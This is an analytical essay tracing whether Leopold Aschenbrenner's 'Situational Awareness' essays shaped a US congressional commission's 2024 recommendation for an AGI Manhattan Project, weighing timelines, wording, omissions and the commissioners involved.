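The letter does not give the date of the commissioners' vote to approve the report. They probably agreed on the recommendations by 11 October, because they had to make such decisions in open meetings and had announced none after that date. That left at most 129 days in which the essays could have affected the text. The period would have been much shorter if they dealt with the AGI programme at the first session.

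The October deadline also helps rule out some other influences. The commissioners had probably settled on the recommendation before Donald Trump won the election on 5 November, so they were not responding to his victory. President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, which he signed on 24 October, also came too late to influence the recommendation.

### The summer of 2024

A commissioner could have learned what Aschenbrenner expected without reading all 165 pages. On the day he published the essays, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released a long interview with him. Eleven days later, John Naughton, the *Observer*'s technology columnist, wrote about the essays under a headline declaring that the US "must make AI its next Manhattan Project". The headline presented Aschenbrenner's forecast as advice. It contained the central idea of the recommendation and appeared five days before the commission's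 first editing session.

By mid-July, the same comparison had appeared in plans for a second Trump administration. According to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), Trump's allies were drafting an executive order that would start a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and immediately review AI regulations they considered unnecessary or burdensome. The Benton Institute, in a summary under the same headline, adds that the draft had a section called "Make America First in AI" and would have created industry-led agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

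The draft order was closer to Karp's position than to Aschenbrenner's. It called for several projects to produce military technology, while Aschenbrenner predicts a single project to build superintelligence. The drafters wanted to loosen the rules on AI companies and give industry a leading role in evaluating models, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the government to take much more control. Going by press accounts, the draft did not make AGI the goal.

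The draft's Manhattan Project comparison may have come from the essays, but it could equally have come from the film, from Karp or from general knowledge. The *Post* described a draft already in progress about six weeks after the essays came out, and work on it may have begun before June.

The report appeared between the commissioners' first and second editing sessions and gave them another possible source for the Manhattan Project comparison. A commissioner who expected Trump to win might have had a practical reason to borrow the comparison, since a proposal in terms that Trump's advisers already used would have been more likely to succeed. If so, the comparison might have come from the draft order and the goal of AGI from the essays, or the essays might have contributed nothing.

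The essays were still attracting attention as the commission finished its work. Ivanka Trump recommended them on X in late September, about two weeks before the last editing session. A commissioner could therefore have discovered them at almost any stage of the editing.

After 19 November, the commission's report became a source for the comparison. On 26 November, for example, The Washington Times (2024) reported that a panel created by Congress wanted a modern-day "Manhattan Project" for advanced AI. An official who made the comparison that December could have been repeating news coverage of the commission. Statements from the summer of 2024 are therefore better evidence of the essays' wider effect than later ones, although some summer statements from mid-July onward could have come from the reports about the draft order.

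### How much the order of events can show

The interval between the essays and the recommendation is mostly a product of the commission's calendar. The commission issues one annual report, and the first after the essays came out on 19 November. A proposal that a commissioner had thought of in January would have become public that day, as would one he first read about in September. The recommendation's appearance in that report could therefore be a coincidence.

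The coincidence is weaker evidence of influence the more likely the commission was to propose an AGI programme in 2024 anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the essays it would have made the proposal in one of its four reports from 2023 to 2026, with each equally likely, so the chance of 2024 would be 25%. Suppose also that the essays' influence would raise that chance to 75%, because commissioners are most likely to act on something they have just read. The likelihood ratio would be 3, and an analyst who started with a 20% probability of influence would end with 43%.

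However, a proposal was probably not equally likely in each of the four years. Congress and the press paid far more attention to AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The commission had new members by the end of 2024, and Trump's allies were preparing their own "Manhattan Projects" that summer. If these changes raised the chance of a proposal in 2024 to 50% even without the essays, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5 and the probability of influence would rise from 20% to only 27%.

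The hearing and the editing schedule suggest that the commissioners agreed on the AGI programme after 4 June, so Situational Awareness could have influenced them. But Hammond, Karp and Helberg had all spoken or written by then, so a common source is equally possible. The commissioners could also have come up with the Manhattan Project comparison themselves at any time. The order of events does little to separate these explanations.

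Dated drafts of the report would help more. The law that opened the commission's editing sessions to the public also generally requires detailed minutes. If the AGI programme was already in the draft that commissioners reviewed on 20 June, someone must have written it before the essays appeared or in the 16 days afterwards, so the essays would be much less likely to have influenced it. If it first appeared in August or later, the essays could have influenced it, but so could the draft order and whatever else the commissioners had read that summer.

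## Wording: what the recommendation shares with the essays

If a commissioner took the AGI programme from Aschenbrenner, the recommendation's wording might show traces of the essays. The natural comparison is with "The Project", the chapter of Situational Awareness about how the government would build superintelligence. The recommendation has fewer than 150 words and the chapter has several thousand, so the recommendation would leave out most of the chapter even if it were based on it. A match is stronger evidence of borrowing if few other people were combining the same ideas by 2024, and an omission is stronger evidence against it if Aschenbrenner thought the missing idea was essential.

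| Feature | "The Project" | The recommendation | Would a match point to borrowing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the Manhattan Project | Yes | Yes | Hardly, because the comparison was common |
| Goal | AGI, then superintelligence | AGI, defined partly as superintelligence | A little |
| A Manhattan Project to build AGI | Yes | Yes | Somewhat, because the combination was less common |
| A race | Against China and other authoritarian states | Yes, but names no rival | Hardly |
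| Contracts with industry | One possible arrangement | The main arrangement | Hardly |
| Priority access to supplies | A "wartime footing", with no legal mechanism | A DX rating | No match on the mechanism |
| Security against theft | Essential | Missing | No match |
| Safety | Essential | Missing | No match |
| Chain of command | Essential | Missing | No match |
| Allies | A coalition of democracies | Missing | No match |
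| Dates | Under way by 2027 or 2028 | Missing | No match |

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Aschenbrenner imagines officials in the Pentagon and Congress asking, in 2026 or 2027, "do we need an AGI Manhattan Project?" The commission recommended one about two years earlier than he predicted. People had compared AI with the atomic bomb for years, and leading AI companies openly described AGI as their goal. The idea of a government Manhattan Project to build AGI before anyone else was less familiar, so its appearance in the recommendation is the best evidence there of borrowing from the essays.

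The shared wording is still far from proof that the essays influenced the recommendation. Within days of the essays' publication, people could have picked up the idea from newspapers without reading the essays themselves. Anyone who already wanted the government to build AGI quickly also had few American precedents to choose from, and the obvious alternative was the moon landings. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely repeated an observation from X that it was telling the commission had not called for an "Apollo Project". The Manhattan Project produced a weapon, so the choice fits Aschenbrenner's view that AGI is more like nuclear weapons than the internet. But it would also come naturally to commissioners whose job is national security.

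Aschenbrenner begins his chapter with "the race to AGI", and the commission wrote of "racing to and acquiring" an AGI "capability". Talk of a race was too common in 2024 to suggest a source. The rest of the commission's phrase sounds more like Pentagon officials, who speak of acquiring capabilities when they buy weapons, than like Aschenbrenner, who writes about summoning superintelligence and reaching the endgame. If the drafter started from the essays, they rewrote the idea in the language of defence procurement.

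Both texts give private companies a large part in the work. Aschenbrenner's suggested joint venture would include cloud providers and AI laboratories, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's list of contractors adds data centre companies. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the chapter of the commission's 2024 report that contains the recommendation, includes a closer match for this list. Its passage on data centres describes the US government meeting "leading AI, AI GPU, and data center companies" to discuss how to build data centres faster and supply them with energy. GPUs are the chips that companies use to train AI models. The drafter could have adapted the list from this passage without drawing on Aschenbrenner.

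The DX rating, which would put the programme's orders ahead of other customers', does not appear in "The Project". Aschenbrenner wants the country to use every GPU it can find and expects a wartime effort to make hundreds of millions more, but he does not name the legal powers this would require. Whoever drafted the recommendation could have known about DX ratings from defence procurement, or might have read about the Manhattan Project and looked for a modern version of the wartime priority General Groves had.

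The commission's plan resembles the wartime B-29 bomber programme, which Aschenbrenner also mentions, at least as closely as it resembles the Manhattan Project. Boeing developed the B-29 in partnership with the military, at a higher cost than the Manhattan Project. The contracts and priority for materials in the commission's plan would suit a programme like this, in which a company builds what the government orders. The commission did not ask for the features that set the Manhattan Project apart, such as extreme secrecy and a single commander with authority over the whole effort.

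### What the commission left out

The recommendation mentions none of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a government project, which are security, safety and command. He pictures researchers working in a SCIF, a facility for handling classified information, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. He wants a clear lead over China partly so the US can "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. He also thinks a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so he wants the government in charge.

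The commission's programme would pay AI companies and give them priority for supplies, but the recommendation does not require them to guard their models, test them for safety or accept government direction. Nor does it call for the laboratories to merge, so they could remain competitors. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, this could be worse than doing nothing. He writes that private efforts "might as well be directly delivering superintelligence to the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party) because their security is so poor. Giving these companies more money and chips would speed up research that China could steal. A commissioner who accepted his whole argument would probably have mentioned security in the recommendation.

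The recommendation's length doesn't fully explain the omissions, because the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was more specific about other programmes. It wanted a joint task force on export controls to have its own budget and staff, report to the national security adviser, and include officials from five named departments. For quantum technology, it asked the White House science office to draw up a supply chain roadmap and allowed for work with "key international partners". It was also worried about espionage, and asked Congress to ban China-based investors from the boards of American startups in strategic industries, partly to keep them from learning company secrets. However, some of its recommendations are even less detailed than the one for an AGI programme, including a single sentence on arms exports to Taiwan.

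The absence of allies is odd because both the essays and the history of the bomb suggest including them. Aschenbrenner's model is the Quebec Agreement, a secret wartime pact between Churchill and Roosevelt to pool their work on nuclear weapons. He also wants an offer to the rest of the world like Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. The commissioners seem to have chosen the Manhattan Project for its speed and scale, without thinking much about how it worked.

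These omissions are evidence mostly against direct influence from the essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recommendation would combine AGI with the Manhattan Project 50% of the time if the essays directly influenced it and 20% of the time if they did not, a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Suppose also that drafters who worked directly from the essays would leave out security, safety and command 30% of the time, while drafters who got the idea elsewhere would do so 80% of the time, a ratio of 0.375. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply to about 0.94, so the wording barely changes the probability of direct influence.

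Drafters who had heard the essays' main idea from other people, however, would know little about the supporting arguments, so they might also leave them out 80% of the time. The omissions would then leave the overall ratio at 2.5. On these numbers, the wording slightly favours indirect influence.

### Searching Chapter 3 for the essays

The chapter has 67 pages of text, about 26 of them on AI. "AGI" appears three times, always in the recommendation, and "superintelligence" does not appear. "Situational awareness" appears once, in its ordinary military sense and unrelated to Aschenbrenner, in a passage about how AI might help Chinese commanders follow events on a battlefield.

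Aschenbrenner's name does not appear in the text, its footnotes or the first 87 endnotes, which cover the chapter up to its discussion of Chinese semiconductor subsidies. The chapter has more than 600 endnotes, so a later one could cite the essays on Chinese technology. But the commission did not attach endnotes to its recommendations, so even if a commissioner had freely admitted taking the AGI programme from the essays, the drafters had no obvious place to cite them. The missing citation is therefore very weak evidence that the essays did not influence the recommendation.

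The citations for ideas that resemble Aschenbrenner's are more informative, because they show that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission used sources older than his essays. Like him, the commission thought that leadership in AI could change the global balance of power, and it cited a Goldman Sachs article from December 2023, six months before the essays. It also shared his concern that American companies help China when they release open models, which anyone can download and build on, and it cited *New York Times* reporting from February 2024.

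The chapter also contains a precedent for the Manhattan Project comparison. It describes Project 596, the national programme that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964, as an early example of how the Chinese state pursues technology. The commissioners could therefore have thought of the American equivalent while reading their own report.

The chapter's view of AI's future is much more conventional than that of the essays. The chapter cites a McKinsey estimate that AI could add up to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, roughly 4 per cent of world output at the time. Its main military concerns are faster data analysis, faster decisions and better targeting. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of technological progress into a few years. The chapter's account of AI gives readers no reason to expect that, or to conclude that the country needs a wartime programme.

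### Where the definition of AGI came from

The commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all "cognitive domains" and outdo the "sharpest human minds" at everything. It wrote that AGI is "generally defined" this way but did not name anyone who defines it so, though the chapter's definition of ordinary AI has an endnote citing IBM and a federal research institute. There was no single accepted definition of AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, refers to autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

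The first half of the commission's definition is close to how many people in the industry describe AGI. The second half is closer to older definitions of superintelligence, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1998 description of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. The drafter may have combined the two ideas, perhaps after reading or hearing that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence. Aschenbrenner argued this, but so did many other people in AI.

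In "The Project", Aschenbrenner writes of AI systems "vastly smarter than the smartest humans", which is similar in meaning to the second half of the commission's definition of AGI. However, he does not use the definition's more distinctive phrases, "cognitive domains" and "sharpest human minds". The definition also leaves out his practical test for AGI, whether a system can do an AI researcher's job, and with it the main reason he gives for urgency.

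The website version of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Recommendations* uses a different verb from the printed report, saying that AGI systems would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". To usurp is to seize a position without any right to it, so the word is almost certainly a mistake for "surpass". The versions also differ in a recommendation on monitoring China's energy stockpiles, where the printed report includes the State Department in a list of agencies and the website omits it.

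In both cases the printed version looks like a correction, so the website may preserve an earlier draft. Someone could also have introduced both mistakes while preparing the web page. If "usurp" was in the draft, it could help a researcher trace the definition, because an article or memo from before November 2024 that misused the word in the same way would probably be the drafter's source or the work of the same person. Aschenbrenner does not use the word in "The Project".

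### Lovely's criticism of the report

Lovely published his article on the day the commission released its report. He noted that the report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always where the commission recommended a race to build it. That same day, Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the proposal, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely looked for evidence of this in the report and found none. He asked Helberg for comment but got no reply.

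Chapter 3 supports Lovely. It shows that China wants to lead the world in AI and use it in war. In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of leading the field by 2030, and in 2020 the military awarded at least 119 AI-related contracts over about eight months. But none of this is evidence of a programme to build AGI. The commission also found that the US led in most of what a country needs for advanced AI, including chips, computing power and models. In April 2024, Alibaba's chairman said Chinese companies were at least two years behind. In July, Baidu's chief executive complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them.

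Lovely went further and argued that China's published goals look like ordinary industrial policy. The 2017 plan called for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which he put at about $190 billion. The data company Statista forecast that China's AI market would be worth $155 billion that year and the US market $224 billion. A government that expected to have AGI by 2030 would presumably have aimed higher. He also cited signs that Chinese leaders were taking AI safety seriously, but warned that governments have reasons to exaggerate their willingness to cooperate.

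He later added a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who summarised what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in China. Gwern found it striking that Hsu saw no Chinese Manhattan Project, because Hsu had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. By this account, Chinese leaders expected to let the Americans spend heavily on AGI, then copy the results and produce them more cheaply. This is second-hand evidence from one well-connected visitor, but it is more direct than anything the commission published about China's plans for AGI.

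Lovely accepted that China might be racing. The 2017 plan was seven years old by then and predated ChatGPT, and a government would be unlikely to publish details of a secret programme. The commissioners had also received classified briefings, so Helberg might have known something he could not reveal. But Lovely found the situation all too similar to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the US. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the US had dozens.

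Helberg also described a race already in progress in 2024, whereas Aschenbrenner made a forecast in "The Project": the Chinese Communist Party will probably have launched "a formidable AGI effort" by the time Washington takes AGI seriously. If Helberg got the idea of a race from the essays, he made the threat sound more immediate than Aschenbrenner had.

Lovely also complained that the commission did not seem to understand the technology. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. It also states that generative AI models "transmit algorithms into text", which Lovely took to be a garbled version of a definition by McKinsey, his former employer. He thought the contradictory definition of AGI was the most revealing error, because it appears in the commission's top recommendation. Lovely incorrectly wrote that the whole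 report had 344 endnotes, since Chapter 3 alone has many more.

A defender of the commission could reply that a report can contain careless errors and still be right about the stakes. The first country to build AGI might gain a decisive military advantage whether or not the commission's staff know the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The US might also have good reason to start before China does, because a lead is easier to keep against a rival that hasn't started. On this view, Helberg's claim was an exaggeration that the recommendation doesn't depend on.

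This is a fair reply to the complaint about technical errors, but it doesn't answer the objection about evidence. Even if AGI is very important, the government needs a crash programme only if there is a reason to hurry, such as a rival close behind or good evidence that AGI is near. Aschenbrenner argues at length that AGI is near. The commission could have made a similar case, but Chapter 3 does not contain one, so Congress would have had to take the urgency on trust.

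Gwern also asked what the US would do after winning. If it built AGI a year before China, China would know that AGI was possible and would start its own programme. He thought the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the US would use its lead to make superintelligence safe, build defences against new weapons and stop other countries from developing their own, but the commission did not offer an answer. And if Hsu was right that China planned to copy American work, proposing a race without better security was a serious mistake.

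### Was the AGI programme a late addition?

The gap between the chapter and the recommendation suggests that a commissioner may have added the AGI programme late, after the staff had done most of their research. The chapter points towards quite different proposals on AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found that the US government had no comprehensive authority to stop Chinese companies from getting around its export controls by renting advanced chips through cloud services in other countries. It also noted that the US had no policy on how open and closed models affect competition with China. Yet none of its 32 recommendations directly addresses either problem.

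The chapter gives more support for some of its other recommendations than for the AGI programme, which it recommends without supporting discussion. The proposal to oversee Chinese involvement in American biotechnology follows several pages on the Chinese companies BGI and WuXi, and the proposed limits on Chinese batteries follow a long discussion of the risks they pose to the power grid. Readers can see why the commission recommended these measures even if they disagree with them.

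The chapter also contains clues about when the staff were writing. It gives BGI's market value as of October 2024, so they were still updating facts in the last weeks of editing, but by then they had little time for new analysis. When the Commerce Department issued 31 pages of export controls on quantum technology in early September, the staff described them briefly and explained in a footnote that they could not fully analyse the controls before finishing the report. The staff would have had time to write at least a few paragraphs about AGI if the commissioners had agreed on the AGI programme in June, but would probably have had to leave the chapter much as it was if the commissioners agreed on it in September or October.

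There are other possible explanations. The chapter is mainly about Chinese technology, so the staff may have thought it was the wrong place to argue for an American programme. They may have doubted that they could find good evidence for the proposal, or the commissioners' reasons may have come from classified briefings. The AGI programme was not the only recommendation with little support in the text. Chapter 3 recommends keeping China-based investors off the boards of American startups, but its 67 pages contain no discussion of whether such investors hold board seats or what they have learned through those seats.

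If the commissioners decided late, they would have had all summer to read or hear about the essays, which could have influenced them. Other sources could have done so just as easily, including the July press reports about the Trump allies' draft order. A late decision would also make the lack of provisions on security, safety and command less surprising, since commissioners who took up the idea in the last few weeks would have had little time to work out the details. They could have known the essays well and still left most of Aschenbrenner's argument out of the recommendation.

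## People: who proposed the recommendation and who read the essays

In February 2025, Michael Kuiken told the news site Axios that he had brought the AGI programme to the other commissioners, recalling what he had argued "when I put this idea on the table". His account is the best evidence so far about where the recommendation came from, because he took part in the discussions. In January 2026 he said on ChinaTalk that Cliff Sims and Jacob Helberg had worked on the recommendation with him, and that the commission had been "way ahead of the curve".

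Kuiken did not say where or when he got the idea. He is plainly proud of the proposal, and people tend to remember ideas they are proud of as their own.

The essays could also have helped the proposal without being its source. In *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026), a Texas National Security Review panel discussion, Kuiken explained that all twelve commissioners have to agree on the report, often after a robust debate. He therefore had to persuade eleven colleagues, and any who had read Aschenbrenner would probably have found an AGI programme less strange.

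### Kuiken's case for the programme

Kuiken mainly argues that the US needs to be the first mover. He told Axios that everyone in AI seemed to be heading towards AGI. The Washington Times reported that when the commission presented its report in November 2024, he warned that the US would be "at a perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got there first. Aschenbrenner also thinks a small lead could be decisive, but he bases this on automated research, and Kuiken gave no mechanism in either set of remarks. Kuiken could have taken the conclusion from the essays without the reasoning, but first-mover advantage is also a familiar idea in business and military planning.

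Kuiken also told the commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. He recalled this in reply to a question about DeepSeek, after the Chinese company's R1 model had startled American investors in January 2025, so hindsight may have affected his memory. But he returned to the point that May, when he said he assumed that China's best work was "behind the curtain" (The Washington Times, 2025). Aschenbrenner worries more about China stealing American research than about secret Chinese breakthroughs, so Kuiken's urgency seems to come more from his years of reading intelligence reports than from Aschenbrenner.

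Kuiken's third argument was about procurement. He said that the space race, the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had all relied on contracts with industry, and that an AGI programme would need contracts with AI companies. Garrison Lovely had thought it significant that the commission did not ask for an Apollo Project, but Kuiken cited Apollo and the Manhattan Project as examples of the same kind of procurement. He may have had other reasons for choosing the Manhattan Project in the recommendation itself. Still, someone who mainly wanted a precedent for large government contracts would not have needed Aschenbrenner to suggest one.

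In May 2025 Kuiken said the programme would need $10 billion to $30 billion over a number of years, which is hard to reconcile with the essays. The top of that range is close to what the Manhattan Project cost, but far below the trillions that Aschenbrenner expects. Kuiken may have been thinking only of the government's share, or of what Congress might accept. But a reader convinced by the essays would have known that $30 billion was far too little for The Project.

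Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He replied that the country would have to confront risks along the way, and that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Aschenbrenner also wants the US government in charge, but partly because he does not trust private companies with superintelligence, whereas Kuiken compared only the two governments. At the May event, Kuiken also dismissed people in Washington who worry about starting an arms race, saying that one is already under way.

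### What he knew before the essays

Kuiken began working in the Senate in July 2001, answering phones. After six weeks he joined the legislative staff of Senator Carl Levin. He later spent twelve and a half years on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the annual defence bill. There he worked on the Pentagon's effort against roadside bombs and saw the Pentagon use machine learning to stay ahead of the people planting them. That background would have made him familiar with multiyear contracts and priority ratings for defence orders, and it could explain the recommendation's procurement language.

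In January 2017 Kuiken became Chuck Schumer's national security adviser. He worked on the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which pays for chip factories and research. The act started as the Endless Frontier Act, a proposal to invest $100 billion in innovation, named after Vannevar Bush's plan for American science after the Second World War. Bush had headed the wartime research office that oversaw the atomic bomb project before the Army took over. On ChinaTalk, Kuiken said the country had lived for eighty years on investments it made during the war. The Manhattan Project would have come easily to mind for him, which makes it more likely that he thought of the comparison himself.

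Kuiken had also heard a good deal about AI from the people building it. In autumn 2023 Schumer held a series of private "AI Insight Forums" for senators, which Kuiken talks about organising in *A Conversation with Mike Kuiken*, an episode of the podcast Memos to the President. The executives expected at the first forum included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Alex Karp of Palantir (Fortune, 2023). Schumer had already held three briefings on AI for senators that summer (Axios, *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum*, 2023). OpenAI's stated purpose is to build AGI, so Kuiken would have had many chances to learn that the industry was aiming for it well before Aschenbrenner published anything about a government project.

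Kuiken left the Senate in the second week of May 2024. Schumer said on the Senate floor that without him "we would be nowhere" in preparing for AI in national security, according to Axios' *Schumer loses longtime national security adviser* (2024). Kuiken had asked Schumer for a seat on the commission, and his commission biography, USCC (2024), shows that he was a member by 10 May. According to the biography, he was also exploring opportunities in the private sector and had a fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University.

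The essays came out less than a month later. Kuiken had just left a demanding job, had followed AI closely for years, and was about to help edit a report on technology and China, so it would not be surprising if he read them. But these facts are also consistent with him already having the AGI programme in mind when he arrived at the commission in May, and nothing he has said settles whether the idea came from the essays.

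Kuiken does not mention Aschenbrenner or the essays in the Axios interview, on ChinaTalk or in the Texas National Security Review panel. His silence means little, because nobody asked him where the idea came from. The panellists spent much of their time on emerging technology but did not bring up the AGI programme, and Kuiken did not mention the Manhattan Project there.

Kuiken also has a link to a possible source other than the essays, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that Eric Schmidt set up to keep the US ahead in technology. SCSP published its own strategy, *Vision for Competitiveness*, in May 2024, a month before the essays. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the two and concludes that Aschenbrenner was probably quite influential, but that fairly mainstream discussions of technology and security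 were already moving in a similar direction. USCC's *Michael Kuiken*, a biography from 2026, says that Kuiken now advises SCSP but not when he started. He probably knew its president, Ylli Bajraktari, by late 2023, since Bajraktari spoke at the second of Schumer's forums. Kuiken could plausibly have got the idea of a large national effort on AI from SCSP, but this doesn't show that anyone there suggested a Manhattan Project for AGI.

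### Helberg, Sims and Schriver

Helberg defended the recommendation to Reuters on the day the commission released it. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reports his disputed claim that China was racing towards AGI. He also described the shortage of energy as an obstacle to training large models and suggested that the government could help by making data centre permits easier to get. Aschenbrenner worries about electricity too, but so did most companies building data centres in 2024. The recommendation does not mention permits, so Helberg was either adding his own idea or drawing on a longer discussion among the commissioners.

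He had many other sources for his views through his work as a venture capital investor, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, and an adviser to Karp. He could have taken from the essays a programme to match the outlook he had already described at the February 2024 hearing, but he has made no known statement about them.

Even less is known about Sims. Kuiken named him as a collaborator but did not describe his role. Sims had worked in the White House during Donald Trump's first term, and he might have heard from friends around Trump about the allies' draft order for military "Manhattan Projects" in the summer of 2024. This is a guess, and it would be no better evidence for the essays' influence than against it.

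Randall Schriver was the commission's vice chair when Axios interviewed him alongside Kuiken, and he has since become chair. CSIS's *The 2025 USCC Annual Report* lists his earlier job as assistant secretary of defense for the Indo-Pacific, which he held for two years under Trump. He joined the commission around the time of Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, so he was a member throughout the work on the 2024 report. He has not claimed to have helped write the AGI recommendation, and in the Axios interview he mostly answered questions about regulation. He thought the Trump administration would accept some rules on AI as the technology developed, and he was more worried about the US being "asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

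Schriver expects the private sector to do most of the work. In May 2025 he said the government had a role even if companies led the technology, and that it needed to change how it buys things. His view is closer to Kuiken's plan of contracts with industry than to The Project. Schriver does not mention the essays in the Axios interview or the Texas National Security Review panel either.

### Aschenbrenner's friends and investors

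Aschenbrenner's known contacts in 2024 were mostly in technology and philanthropy. The fullest account of them is Goldman's (2025) *Fortune* article, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*. Aschenbrenner entered Columbia at 15, and at 17 he won a grant from a programme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. He helped found the university's chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has taken a strong interest in the risks of AI. He then worked for the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and joined OpenAI in 2023.

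A former OpenAI employee told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had previewed themes from the essays in a talk at a company-wide meeting. If so, his colleagues could have repeated his ideas to people in Washington before June 2024. They may also have had the same ideas without him. A specialist in AI governance, whom Goldman does not name, said that Aschenbrenner had written up "what was already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs". Gladstone AI, a company that studied how the government might run a superintelligence project, similarly writes in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that people in the Silicon Valley AI scene had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the essays brought the idea to a wider public.

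This supports the common-source explanation. If the idea was widespread in the laboratories, a Senate adviser who dealt with their chief executives could have picked it up in 2023. However, both accounts date from 2025, when the essays and the recommendation were well known, and people often feel they had been saying the same thing all along. A memo or talk dated 2022 or 2023 would be better evidence.

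Aschenbrenner launched his investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, at about the same time as the essays. His first backers included Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who invest together, and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading one of Aschenbrenner's blog posts in 2023. Patrick Collison reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, and Stripe funds *Works in Progress*, a magazine that published his writing. The fund's director of research is Carl Shulman, who has long studied AI forecasting and once worked at Peter Thiel's hedge fund.

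By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, having gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year. It buys shares in companies that make chips, generate power and run data centres. Federal spending on AGI would probably help many of these companies, so Aschenbrenner has a financial interest in policies like the commission's. Some former colleagues complained to Goldman about this. But his financial interest is not evidence that he lobbied for such a programme, and most of the money came after the commission finished its report.

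### Did officials read the essays?

Goldman writes that policymakers and national security officials circulated the essays as eagerly as a classified intelligence assessment, and that Aschenbrenner holds private discussions with policymakers. She doesn't name any of these people or attribute either claim to a source. She says she spoke to more than a dozen friends, former colleagues and acquaintances of Aschenbrenner, along with investors and Silicon Valley insiders, many of whom spoke anonymously. People like these would know who had invested in the fund but much less about what Pentagon officials were circulating. Aschenbrenner declined to comment.

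Goldman may well be right. She could have spoken to officials who asked her not to describe them, and essays this popular must have reached some people in government. But she doesn't say when officials passed the essays around, and if they did so in 2025, they could not have affected a report the commission finished in October 2024. The commissioners do not work for the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, so someone would still have had to pass the essays or their argument on to them.

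She compares the essays to the Long Telegram, the diplomat George Kennan's 1946 warning from Moscow about the Soviet Union. Kennan sent it to the State Department, so historians know who received it first. Aschenbrenner put the essays on a public website, where any official could read them without leaving a record.

One of Goldman's named sources, Scott Aaronson, is a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI. When he read the essays, he felt that some general or national security official would read them too and decide to act. This was an informed guess by a sympathetic reader who did not know of any particular general. He later worried that people in Washington who want to speed up AI would use the essays whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

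Ivanka Trump is the most prominent publicly known reader in politics. She praised the essays on X in late September 2024, before the election. She had been an adviser in her father's first White House but held no office at the time. Her post must have brought the essays to many Republicans who do not follow AI. It came too late to inspire any proposal the commissioners discussed that summer. It could have encouraged them to keep such a proposal in the draft, but there is no sign that any of them saw it.

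Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, held views that overlapped with Aschenbrenner's. In January 2025, three days before leaving office, he warned that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether the US or China won the race. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he observed that private companies were developing AI outside the government, unlike atomic weapons. Aschenbrenner expects the government to end this arrangement. But Sullivan had been thinking about the race since at least 2022, when he organised an exercise in which officials from several agencies planned for an AI arms race with China, possibly including the arrival of AGI, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. His 2025 warning is therefore poor evidence that he had read the essays, let alone that they had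 changed his mind.

Dean Ball read Aschenbrenner's essays. He influenced policy as a senior adviser on AI in the Trump White House's science office, and after leaving he talked about the job in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. In *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he discusses Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI resembles the Manhattan Project because it will need enormous and expensive infrastructure. Ball leans against using the Manhattan Project or nuclear weapons to think about AGI. Nothing connects him to the commission's recommendation.

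### From Aschenbrenner to the commissioners

The table lists the steps by which the idea could have travelled. A step is documented if a public record or a participant's statement supports it, plausible if there was a good opportunity for it to happen, and unsupported if it was merely possible.

| From | To | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuiken | The other commissioners | He says he proposed the programme to them | Documented |
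| The essays | Kuiken | He followed AI and had just left the Senate | Plausible |
| The essays | Helberg | He followed AI and knew people in the industry | Plausible |
| The essays | Sims or Schriver | Nothing specific | Unsupported |
| Aschenbrenner | Patrick Collison | They reportedly met in 2021, and Collison later backed the fund | Documented |
| Patrick Collison | Kuiken | Collison spoke at a forum in the series Kuiken helped organise | Plausible that they met, unsupported that they discussed a government AGI project |
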